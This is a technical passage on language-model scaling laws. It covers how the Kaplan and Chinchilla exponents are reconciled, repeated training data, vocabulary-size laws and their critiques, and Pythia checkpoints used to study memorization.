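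The comparison is an imperfect test of the allocation rule. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly modified tokenizer and a different mix of text, and some of its lead must come from these changes. The team warned that more of the test passages may have leaked into its training text, which was four times as large, so they put more weight on question answering than on loss. They had only two comparable runs at this scale and none at intermediate scales. The small-scale test was better controlled and also supports the rule.

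The re-estimated formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.03 nats below Gopher's, and nothing in it converts that difference into exam marks.

### How 0.076 and 0.34 can describe the same curve

The 2020 exponent for model size, 0.076, describes the whole loss, while the 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula describes only the part above E.

If data is unlimited, the data term vanishes. With the published constants, the size term at 1 billion parameters is 406.4 / (10⁹)^0.34, or 0.35 nats, and the total loss is 2.04 nats. Only the size term, 17 percent of the total, falls as the model grows, so the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is 0.34 × 0.17, or about 0.06. At 100 million parameters, the slope is 0.11. The 2020 figure lies between these two.

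For very small models the floor is not enough to reconcile the two laws. At 1 million parameters the size term dominates, and the slope is 0.23, three times what Kaplan and colleagues found. The rest of the gap comes mainly from how the two teams counted parameters. Pearce and Song found that for the Chinchilla models the total count is close to

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. A small model's total therefore grows much more slowly than its non-embedding count, and so its loss falls more slowly when plotted against the latter. The table combines this relation with the Chinchilla formula.

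| Non-embedding parameters | Total parameters | Loss with unlimited data | Slope against total parameters | Slope against non-embedding parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 3.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 3.02 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 100 million | 122 million | 2.41 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 2.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | 1.76 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

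Between 1 million and 1 billion non-embedding parameters, the slope in the last column averages 0.09 and varies little. A plot of those losses without a floor would be a nearly straight line with a slope not far from 0.076. The laws differ clearly only for larger models, where the Chinchilla curve flattens and the 2020 line continues at the same slope.

The same adjustment works for compute. Kaplan and colleagues had a raw exponent of 0.057, while the Chinchilla formula implies 0.155 with the published constants and 0.178 with the re-estimated ones. Pearce and Song used the formula to generate artificial loss curves for 20 models covering the 2020 range of sizes. When they left out the embeddings and fitted a line without a floor, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

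In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found a similar effect in six models from Pythia, a public suite of language models. Omitting the floor from the fit cut the exponent nearly in half and made the squared error almost ten times as large.

### What went wrong with the 2020 allocation

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Lowering the learning rate gradually towards the end of a run improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) planned this decline over about 130 billion tokens for every model. After 10 billion tokens, the learning rate had therefore barely begun to fall, and the loss was higher than a run planned for 10 billion tokens would have reached. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers the related explanation that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from early stretches of training, before the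 models had converged.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the schedule explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounts for little of the difference. They imitated the 2020 set-up with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected one feature at a time, using more than 900 training runs across two collections of web text. They started from 0.88, the 2020 exponent before its correction for batch size.

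| Set-up | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also counting the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest correction was to count the compute used by the output layer, which turns the network's final result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left this layer out of their estimate, which understated compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. Because the error is larger for small models, it changes the slope of the fitted line.

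Warmup is an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 study used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, which for a small model can be longer than the best run. Small models needed extra text to get past it, so at low compute budgets the best runs appeared to need a lot of data. At higher budgets the warmup no longer mattered, so the study underestimated how fast the need for data grows with compute and overestimated how fast the best model size grows.

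The last correction was to choose the batch size, the learning rate and a smoothing setting of the optimizer separately for each model size. In this final set-up, the learning rate stayed constant during each run, and the exponent still came out at 0.50 to 0.52. Matching the learning rate's decline to the length of each run lowered the loss but barely changed the best model size.

Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They fitted simulated curves over the 2020 range of model sizes, excluding embeddings, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 for the best model size. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Barkeshli and colleagues found almost the same contrast in two-layer networks. Pearce and Song's results differ from those of Porian and colleagues partly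 because Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected figure of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from 0.88.

Porian and colleagues have the better evidence on the remaining difference because their runs used about a thousand times as much compute and came close to the original set-up. They tuned their settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they ended up confirming, which could have biased the result, but they checked for this and judged the effect small. Both studies agree that the 2020 exponent was too high and that the learning-rate decline was not the main reason.

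### Repeated text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that the model trains on each token once. This is a problem for very large models, because a model with 530 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much a second or tenth pass through the same text is worth. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with an effective amount of data:

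D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant, about 15. With four passes, R is 3 and the text is equivalent to 3.7U fresh tokens, nearly the full 4U. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5U and forty to 14.9U. The total never exceeds 16U, regardless of the number of passes. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained for one pass on 178 billion.

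Scarce text also changes the best split of compute, because extra parameters lose their value faster than extra passes over the same text. A developer short of text should therefore put more of any additional compute into passes. With 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, a model sized by this rule had 27 percent fewer parameters and a lower loss than one sized by the Chinchilla rule.

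The formula cannot represent harm from repetition, although Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss of some models rise partway through training, for example with 44 passes over the data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* sets out to measure how many passes a diffusion model of a given size can make before its performance gets worse. Diffusion models learn to fill in missing tokens instead of predicting only the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the effective-data formula to both kinds of model and concludes that diffusion models do better when text is scarce, so the value of a repeated token depends on the training method as well as the text.

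Unnoticed repetition of training text may also explain some of the disagreement over exponents. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed the high figure to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues found 0.518 on the same dataset, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs were long enough to go through the text more than once.

### Training past the optimum

The compute-optimal split leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for each input or output token, so a smaller model saves compute for as long as it is in use.

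Under the re-estimated formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same predicted loss. Training it would take 30 percent more compute than Chinchilla did, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ operations. In use, it would save 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each.

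Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of using the model to the Chinchilla calculation and similarly concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. They trained 47 models to check this and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They also found that a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimates the benefit of additional tokens at extreme ratios. The break-even point above may therefore be somewhat optimistic, and the error would grow for an even smaller model.

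Developers have widely adopted this practice. Even Llama 3.1-405B, a very large model, was trained on nearly 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the Chinchilla ratio. A model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter is not evidence against the Chinchilla law, because its developer was probably minimizing something other than training compute alone.

### Better fits than the standard formula

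Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the formula is the best description of the 240 recovered DeepMind runs. They fitted it to 80 percent of the runs and used it to predict the other 20 percent, repeating this for 20 random splits. They did the same with a small neural network and with kernel regression, a standard method that estimates each value from nearby data points. Each alternative had slightly more than half the formula's squared error on the held-out runs.

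They also fitted a separate curve for loss against data at each model size. The squared error was about a sixth of the standard formula's, but separate curves would fit more closely in any case because they have many more adjustable constants. More informatively, the data exponent varied from roughly 0.3 to 0.6 between sizes, whereas the standard formula assumes a single β. This agrees with Videau and colleagues' finding that the gain from more data depends on model size.

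Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing the standard formula with a neural network. That seems right for estimating losses within the range of the data, which is what a random split of the data tests. But developers mostly want to predict runs larger than any they have done, and there little constrains a flexible method's predictions. A better formula may not help much with such runs either. On one large set of runs, Videau and colleagues' law had an error of 2.32 for the furthest extrapolations, against 2.46 for the standard formula, a difference within the margin of error.

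The recommended split between model size and data still holds when the method changes. Barkeshli and colleagues used the neural network's predictions to calculate that the best model size grows as C^0.48 and the best amount of data as C^0.50, where C is compute.

### Why the advice could change while the power law held

The correction left the power laws in place. In both the 2020 and 2022 studies, loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data and compute. The 2022 study added a floor to the loss, which Kaplan and colleagues had expected, and GPT-3's loss was close to the 2020 forecast. But the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data was badly wrong, because forecasting loss and choosing a model size depend on different features of the same experimental results.

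A forecast extends the loss along one path of growth, but the best model size depends on small differences in loss between paths. Measurement errors too small to spoil a forecast can therefore greatly change the apparent best size, especially if they affect small models more than large ones, as leaving the output layer out of the count and using a long warmup did. A close fit to the loss is weak evidence for the advice researchers derive from it, and training models that depart from that advice, as the DeepMind team did, provides stronger evidence.

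The constants in a scaling law depend on the training procedure as well as the model and the text. If the procedure suits some model sizes better than others, the difference affects the fitted exponent, and the formula doesn't show this. The finding that model size and data should grow equally might also be partly due to the procedure. Barkeshli and colleagues tried maximal update parameterization, a way of adjusting a network's initial values and learning rates to its width, on small networks with two and four layers. The best model size then grew only as C^0.42. They call this result preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the same would hold for large models. If it did, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have to change.

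## Vocabulary size as a variable the first laws left out

Kaplan and colleagues used the same vocabulary for every model, so their experiments could not show what a different one would do. They also left the vocabulary's embedding parameters out of N, because models with different numbers of layers then fell on one curve instead of several. They took this as a sign that developers could shrink the embedding matrix without harming performance.

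That suggestion went beyond the evidence. The matrix has one row per token and one column per unit of width, so it holds V × d numbers, where V is the vocabulary size and d is the model's width. In the 2020 runs, its size changed only when the width did. A developer can also shrink the matrix by using a smaller vocabulary, but the tokenizer then cuts text into more pieces, and none of the runs tested the effect of doing this.

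Later developers chose very different vocabulary sizes. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 7B has 256,000, although the two models are about the same size. In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024) blame this spread on the neglect of vocabulary in earlier scaling laws and set out to find the best V for a given compute budget.

### Comparing losses across vocabularies

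Loss per token is not a fair way to compare models with different tokenizers, because it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. Suppose two models give the same 400-byte passage the same probability, for a total loss of 200 nats each. (An English letter takes one byte.) If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5 nats, though the predictions are equally good.

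One remedy is to divide the total loss, in bits, by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. The result is called bits per byte if the length is in bytes, or bits per character if it is in characters. Both models in the example score 0.72 bits per byte.

The other remedy, which Tao and colleagues chose, compares the model with a predictor that knows only how common each token is:

L_u = average of −ln (p / q)

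Here p is the probability the model gives to the next token, and q is that token's overall frequency. If a token makes up 5 percent of the text and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, it contributes −ln 10, or about −2.3 nats, to the loss. Lower scores are better, and a useful model has a negative score. Tao and colleagues describe this normalised loss as insensitive to vocabulary and report that it closely tracks bits per character.

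The two measures can still give different results. Suppose the frequency-only predictor has a total loss of 700 nats with the first tokenizer above and 640 with the second. The normalised losses are then (200 − 700) / 100 = −5.0 and (200 − 640) / 80 = −5.5, although the models make the same predictions. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) explain why in general in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*. The normalised loss is the difference in loss per byte between the model and the frequency-only predictor, multiplied by the number of bytes per token, and both the predictor and the number of bytes per token change with the tokenizer.

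### Why an intermediate vocabulary is best

Most current tokenizers use byte pair encoding (BPE). This procedure starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, until the list reaches the chosen length. A longer list therefore contains longer tokens and cuts the same text into fewer pieces. Tao and colleagues fitted the number of tokens per character as

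f(V) = 0.0064 (ln V)² − 0.1581 ln V + 1.2047

which gives 0.33 at 4,000 tokens and 0.25 at 32,000. The compute needed to train on H characters is then

C ≈ 6 × (N_nv + V × d) × H × f(V)

where N_nv is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary. The team counts V × d only once, for the output layer, because looking up a row of the input table takes hardly any computation. A larger V lowers f(V) but raises the cost of each token. The table shows the net effect of doubling the vocabulary for two models, one with 33 million non-vocabulary parameters and a width of 512, the other with 2.87 billion and a width of 3,200.

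| Change in V | Tokens for the same text | Compute, 33 million parameters | Compute, 2.87 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | −10% | −5% | −9% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | −9% | +1% | −8% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | −8% | +11% | −6% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | −6% | +26% | −2% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | −3% | +45% | +3% |

Enlarging the small model's vocabulary stops saving compute at around 8,000 tokens because the output layer soon makes up much of the network. The larger model's limit is about 64,000 tokens.

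Enlarging the vocabulary also adds tokens that are harder to learn, because the tokens added last are the rarest and each needs its own row of parameters. In a training run of 67 billion tokens, a token that occurs once in every hundred million appears only about 670 times, which gives the model few examples to learn its row from. Tao and colleagues trained models with different vocabularies and compared them at equal compute. At each compute budget, the loss first fell as V grew and then rose, and the vocabulary size with the lowest loss increased with the budget.

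### Three estimates of the growth rate

For their first estimate, Tao and colleagues trained models of six sizes, with 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters, and varied V from 4,000 to 96,000 at each size. They picked out the configurations with the lowest normalised loss at each level of compute, interpolating between runs, and fitted

N_nv = 0.08 × C^0.50

V × d = 0.20 × C^0.42

H = 6.42 × C^0.50

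The best number of vocabulary parameters grows as the 0.84 power (0.42/0.50) of the number of non-vocabulary parameters. The team set the exponents for model size and amount of text equal, following Hoffmann and colleagues, so their equality is not a finding. The formulas imply about 80 characters of text, or roughly 20 tokens, per non-vocabulary parameter.

The second estimate uses the compute formula. For each model size, the team found the V that minimized the compute needed to process a fixed text, as in the table above, and measured how that V grew with model size. This method assumes that training on a given text leads to the same loss whatever the vocabulary size, so it ignores the problem of rare tokens. The team therefore took only the growth rate from it, an exponent of 0.83, and applied it to the best vocabulary size found by experiment in a small model.

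For the third, they added a vocabulary term to the Chinchilla formula:

L_u = −E + A₁/N_nv^0.447 + A₂/N_v^0.671 + B/D^0.447

N_v is V × d and D is the number of tokens. With compute fixed, increasing N_v by 1 percent lowers the vocabulary term by 0.671 percent of its value. It also makes the whole model slightly larger, by 1 percent of the vocabulary's share of the parameters, and so leaves slightly fewer tokens. As long as that share is small, these effects balance when

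N_v^1.671 ∝ N_nv × D^0.447

If D grows in proportion to N_nv, then N_v grows as N_nv to the power 1.447/1.671, or 0.87.

The three exponents are close, and Tao and colleagues settle on 0.83. The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first and third come from the same training runs and the second takes its starting point from a small model. All three also assume that parameters and data grow equally.

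### From 7 billion to 70 billion parameters

The second method gives a vocabulary of about 67,000 tokens, or 274 million vocabulary parameters, for a model with 7 billion non-vocabulary parameters and a width of 4,096. A model ten times as large should have 10^0.83, or 6.8, times as many vocabulary parameters, for a total of 1.86 billion. At a width of 8,192, each token takes twice as many parameters, so this total is enough for about 226,000 tokens, compared with the paper's figure of 231,000.

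| Non-vocabulary parameters | Width | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3,200 | 39,000 | 43,000 | 37,000 |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | 62,000 | 67,000 | 60,000 |
| 70 billion | 8,192 | 212,000 | 231,000 | 218,000 |
| 300 billion | 16,384 | 356,000 | 389,000 | 383,000 |

The number of tokens in the vocabulary, V, grows more slowly than the number of vocabulary parameters because wider models need more parameters per token. If depth and width grow together, width rises as the cube root of model size, so V rises roughly as the square root of model size.

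Llama 2 70B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about a seventh of the predicted size. By the same account, a model trained on much more text than the compute-optimal amount needs a larger vocabulary than the table gives. Llama 2 7B, for example, was trained on 2 trillion tokens when about 150 billion would have been optimal. In models with 302 million non-vocabulary parameters, Tao and colleagues found that the best vocabulary size fell from 16,000 to 10,000 when text was scarce and rose to 24,000 when it was plentiful.

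The prediction for 70 billion parameters is a long extrapolation, to a model about 60 times as large as any in the fit and a vocabulary more than twice as large as any the team trained with. Developers have since moved to larger vocabularies, such as Llama 3's 128,000 tokens, but they have other reasons for doing so, including support for more languages.

### The test at 2.87 billion parameters

Tao and colleagues then trained larger models, with 2.87 billion non-vocabulary parameters, and compared the usual vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with the size their third method predicted. They made the comparison with too little training text for the model's size, with a balanced amount, and with more than enough. The scores are average percentages on seven sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

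| Amount of text | Compute | Predicted V | Score with V = 32,000 | Score with predicted V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 24,000 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| Balanced | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 35,000 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| More than enough | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 43,000 | 50.3 | 51.6 |

The predicted vocabulary did better each time, including when it was the smaller of the two. But the reported error on a single task is about one point, ranging from 0.5 to 2.1. If the errors on the seven tasks are independent, the average has an error of about 0.5 points, and the difference between two averages has an error of about 0.7. Only the last gain is clearly larger than that. Both models answered the same questions, which should make the comparison more precise than this calculation suggests. However, each vocabulary had only one training run, and the reported errors leave out the variation between runs.

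In the balanced comparison, the two vocabularies hardly differ, so even a correct law should predict almost no gain. Schaeffer and Koyejo used the released formula to calculate a difference of 0.000045 nats per token. In the largest released run, the loss varied by about 0.009 nats from one checkpoint to the next. The extra 0.6 points may be real, but the law does not predict them.

### A possible error in the fit

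Schaeffer and Koyejo also report a units error in the third method's code, which evaluates f at V/1000 instead of V when converting characters to tokens. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gives 0.73 tokens per character instead of 0.25. The error also exaggerates how quickly the token count falls as the vocabulary grows, and the fit may therefore overstate the value of a large vocabulary.

With the actual token counts, the best vocabulary for the balanced test is about 20,000 instead of 35,000, and by the formula 35,000 is slightly worse than 32,000. The best vocabulary stayed below 32,000 in each of 60 refits that left out one training run. The new estimate is still imprecise, since fits that fix the best vocabulary anywhere from 10,000 to 64,000 match the losses almost equally well. Schaeffer and Koyejo had not yet released their code when they wrote up this correction, so it needs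 independent checking. If it holds, it invalidates the third method's predictions but not the measured scores or the compute argument.

Their other objection is to the choice of measure. Tao and colleagues supported their measure, the normalised loss, by citing its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across all the models. The correlation is that high mostly because larger models do better on both measures. After Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the differences between model sizes, it fell to 0.057. For every model size, bits per character was lowest with a vocabulary of 96,256 tokens, the largest trained, while the normalised loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

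This comparison shows that the measures disagree, but not that a vocabulary of 96,256 tokens is best for a given compute budget. Tao and colleagues describe training models with different vocabularies for the same number of steps, so by the final checkpoint a model with a larger vocabulary has used more compute and read more text. They also describe interpolating to equal compute, but this comparison uses the final checkpoints.

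Bits per byte is also biased, according to Schaeffer and Koyejo, because an untrained model's score depends on its tokenizer. If the model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, its score in bits per byte is log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. On English web text, this score is lowest, at 3.24, with a BPE vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The tokenizer lowers the score before any training because its vocabulary already contains common English strings. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can give all untrained models the same score while also giving identical predictions identical scores and giving the true probabilities the best score.

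A scaling law can reasonably count that head start, because a developer wants to know which combination of tokenizer and model predicts text best for the money, and bits per byte shows this directly. But it is a poor guide to usefulness. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared more than 70 tokenizers, using the same network and documents for each, and found correlations of only −0.30 to +0.02 between bits per byte and scores on four tests of grammar, arithmetic and programming.

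### Token length at a fixed vocabulary cost

With BPE, a larger vocabulary makes tokens longer, but it also makes the output layer use more compute. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. Most of their models, built at Meta, read raw bytes and group them into segments inside the network, starting a new segment where the next byte is hard to predict. Only the segments pass through the main part of the model. The team could therefore change the average segment length without adding parameters. They trained 988 models of this kind, with 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters and 1 to 12 bytes per segment, and another 320 with ordinary tokenizers.

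Their first result concerns how to measure data. If B is the number of bytes and T the number of bytes per token (or segment), compute is roughly 6 × N × B / T. The team fitted the best amount of data as

B ∝ C^0.475 × T^0.479

The exponent of T would be 1 if each parameter needed a fixed number of tokens, and 0.5 if each needed a fixed number of bytes. The measured exponent is close to 0.5. When tokens become twice as long, the compute per byte halves, so the same total compute should allow about 1.4 times as much text and a model about 1.4 times as large.

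For English, the best ratio of training text to model size was about 60 bytes per parameter, counting only parameters in the main part of the network. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, that is 13 tokens per parameter. The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to tokens of 3 bytes. This doesn't contradict Tao and colleagues, who measured text in characters for the same reason.

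Bytes are not a universal unit either. Limisiewicz and colleagues padded English text with dummy bytes, which doubled its size without adding information. The best number of bytes per parameter rose from 62 to 91, and the best segment length rose from 3.7 to 7.0 bytes. For Hindi, which takes about 2.6 times as many bytes as English for the same content, the best segment length was about 8 bytes.

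The second result appears to conflict with the advice to use larger vocabularies. The best segment length fell as compute grew, from 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ operations to 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹. Models with ordinary tokenizers showed a similar trend. To shorten BPE tokens without changing how much compute the output layer uses, the team disabled 90 percent of a 128,000-token vocabulary but kept all its parameters. They also tried single characters and SuperBPE, a variant of BPE whose tokens can span several words. The table gives the lowest bits per byte for each.

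| Compute | Characters (1.01 bytes per token) | BPE, 90% disabled (3.71) | Full BPE (4.57) | SuperBPE (6.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 | 1.068 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.858 |

At the smallest compute budget, the shorter BPE tokens are 0.018 bits per byte behind the full vocabulary, and at the largest they are 0.001 ahead. Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the final difference is small and base their claim on the fitted trend. For ordinary tokenizers, that fit puts the best token length at 1577 / C^0.129 bytes, which is 4.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 2.8 at 2 × 10²¹. At the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, it gives less than one byte per token, which makes no sense for a tokenizer built from bytes. The formula also predicts a lead of 0.009 for the shorter BPE tokens at the largest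 budget tested, several times the measured gap. The character models probably make the fitted trend too steep, since they began a long way behind and caught up quickly. All the runs used the same learning rate, which may have suited some model sizes better than others.

### How far the results conflict

For small models, the two studies mostly measure different things. Tao and colleagues asked how many tokens a vocabulary should have when each one adds compute to the output layer. That added compute matters less as the rest of the model grows, which is enough to explain why larger models can use larger vocabularies. Limisiewicz and colleagues held the compute nearly constant and asked how long the tokens should be. Their experiment with disabled tokens does not show that a 70-billion-parameter model should have a small vocabulary, because the disabled tokens still took up space and compute.

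The two studies do conflict on very large models, where the output layer accounts for a small part of the compute. Tao and colleagues recommend moving from 32,000 tokens to 231,000 for a model with 70 billion parameters, which lengthens the average token from 3.9 to 4.4 characters by the formula for f(V). The trend Limisiewicz and colleagues found points towards shorter tokens.

One explanation, from Limisiewicz and colleagues, is that the two teams tested their models differently. Tao and colleagues gave each model the same number of tokens of context, so models with longer tokens could see more of the preceding text, which makes prediction easier. Limisiewicz and colleagues gave each model the same number of bytes of context. Their comparison is fairer on this point and rests on many more runs, so it is the better evidence on token length. But neither team trained a model with more than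 about 7 billion parameters, so the direct evidence does not establish the best vocabulary size for a model with 70 billion.

Other work supports larger vocabularies under some conditions. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo's literature review, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found lower loss with larger input vocabularies in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*. This is compatible with both studies because a larger input table adds almost no computation and the input vocabulary can differ from the output vocabulary. The review also cites Chung and Kim (2025), who found that the benefit of a larger vocabulary comes mainly from the most common words. Rare tokens may therefore contribute little even when a model has enough text to learn them.

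*Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu, 2026) presents its results as support for Tao and colleagues. It reports three models with 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters in total, which reached 1.399, 1.387 and 1.397 bits per byte with vocabularies of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 tokens respectively. But for a network of this size, the 0.83 rule gives a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, midway on a logarithmic scale between the two smaller ones, so the experiment could hardly test the rule. Each model also had only about 160 million training tokens, far less than one per parameter.

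Mittal and colleagues mainly study the cost of running a model after training. To produce each token, the hardware has to read the whole output layer from memory. When it answers many requests at once, one read serves all of them, so a large vocabulary costs less per request, and its longer tokens reduce the number of steps. Mittal and colleagues estimate that the cheapest vocabulary is about 32,000 tokens for one request at a time and considerably larger for big batches. For batches of 64 requests, the paper inconsistently gives about 524,000 tokens in one place and 131,000 in another. In their models with a 38-million-parameter network, bits per byte varied by less than 2 percent across vocabularies of 8,192 to 262,144 tokens, so for models that small, it could be reasonable to choose the vocabulary size based on serving cost.

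## Pythia: what saved checkpoints show that final loss does not

A scaling law that includes vocabulary size still predicts only a model's loss. It does not describe which passages the model can recite, which facts it has learned, or when in training these things changed. To study them, researchers need models of several sizes, checkpoints from throughout training, and a record of the text each checkpoint had been trained on. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the public collections of language models and found none that offered all three. Some of Meta's OPT models, for example, had only two public checkpoints, and Meta had not released their training text. The team, based mainly at the research group EleutherAI, therefore trained its own models.

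### Eight sizes, the same text in the same order

The Pythia suite has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size once on the Pile, the collection of English text on which DeepMind had compared Chinchilla with Gopher, and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion tokens, so training on it took about one and a half passes. The eight models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order.

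The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps. It also released a tool that reconstructs every batch of training text, so anyone studying a model at step 65,000 can see exactly which text it had been trained on by then.

Pythia is a suite of models for studying training, not a new scaling law. Every model trains on the same number of tokens, D, so the number of tokens per parameter falls from about 4,300 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest. Only the largest is close to the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. The table uses the re-estimated Chinchilla formula to split each model's reducible loss into its two terms. The constants come from different text and a different tokenizer, so the values are only a rough guide.

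| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size term (nats) | Data term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 4,300 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 160M | 1,900 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 410M | 730 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 1.0B | 300 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1.4B | 210 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 2.8B | 110 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 6.9B | 43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 12B | 25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The data term is the same in every row, so nobody could separate it from the irreducible loss, E, using only the final models. D varies across the earlier checkpoints, but they are poor substitutes for shorter training runs because the learning rate declines over the full 143,000 steps. The suite is more useful for other questions. Researchers have used it, for example, to test a theory that loss falls as models acquire separate skills.

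### Memorization and the order of training

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text contains private information. Some members of the Pythia team expected models to memorize more of the text that comes late in training, because the models would have less time to absorb it into a general representation. If that were right, a developer could protect sensitive passages by placing them early in the training data.

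To test this, Biderman and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 32. They then counted the memorized sequences in successive batches of 512. If memorized sequences fall at random, with a constant average of λ per batch, the share of batches that contain exactly k of them follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

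If models memorized mostly late text, more batches would contain very few or very many memorized sequences than a Poisson distribution predicts. The counts for the 12B model fitted that distribution very closely, with and without deduplication, so a passage's position in training hardly affects whether the model memorizes it. Developers therefore cannot protect a passage by moving it, but the Pythia paper suggests placing sensitive passages early so that developers can check for memorization before paying for the whole run.

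The test could miss a weak effect, because it pools all the batches and the team judged the fit from a plot. Suppose the average batch has five memorized sequences and the rate climbs steadily from 10 percent below average to 10 percent above it during training. The variance of the counts would then be less than 2 percent higher than under a constant rate, a difference that would be hard to see on a plot.

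### Predicting which passages a large model will memorize

A developer who wants to prevent a large model from memorizing a particular passage could first train a small model on the same text and see whether it memorizes the passage. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach with Pythia, using each smaller model to predict what the 12B model memorizes. Precision is the share of the small model's memorized sequences that the 12B model also memorized, and recall is the share of the 12B model's memorized sequences that the small model also memorized. The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the size of the small model's memorized set relative to the 12B model's.

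| Model | Precision | Recall | Sequences memorized, relative to 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.21 |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.43 |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.60 |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.72 |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.90 |

Recall matters most here, because the finished model could memorize a passage that the prediction missed. Even the 6.9B model, which took more than half the compute of the 12B model, missed a fifth of the sequences that the 12B model memorized. Partly trained copies of the 12B model did no better for the compute they used. Their recall was 0.50 after 16 percent of training and passed 0.9 only after 86 percent. (An earlier draft reported much higher figures because of an error in the analysis code.) Plots of recall against compute did not form the straight lines on logarithmic axes that scaling studies usually find.

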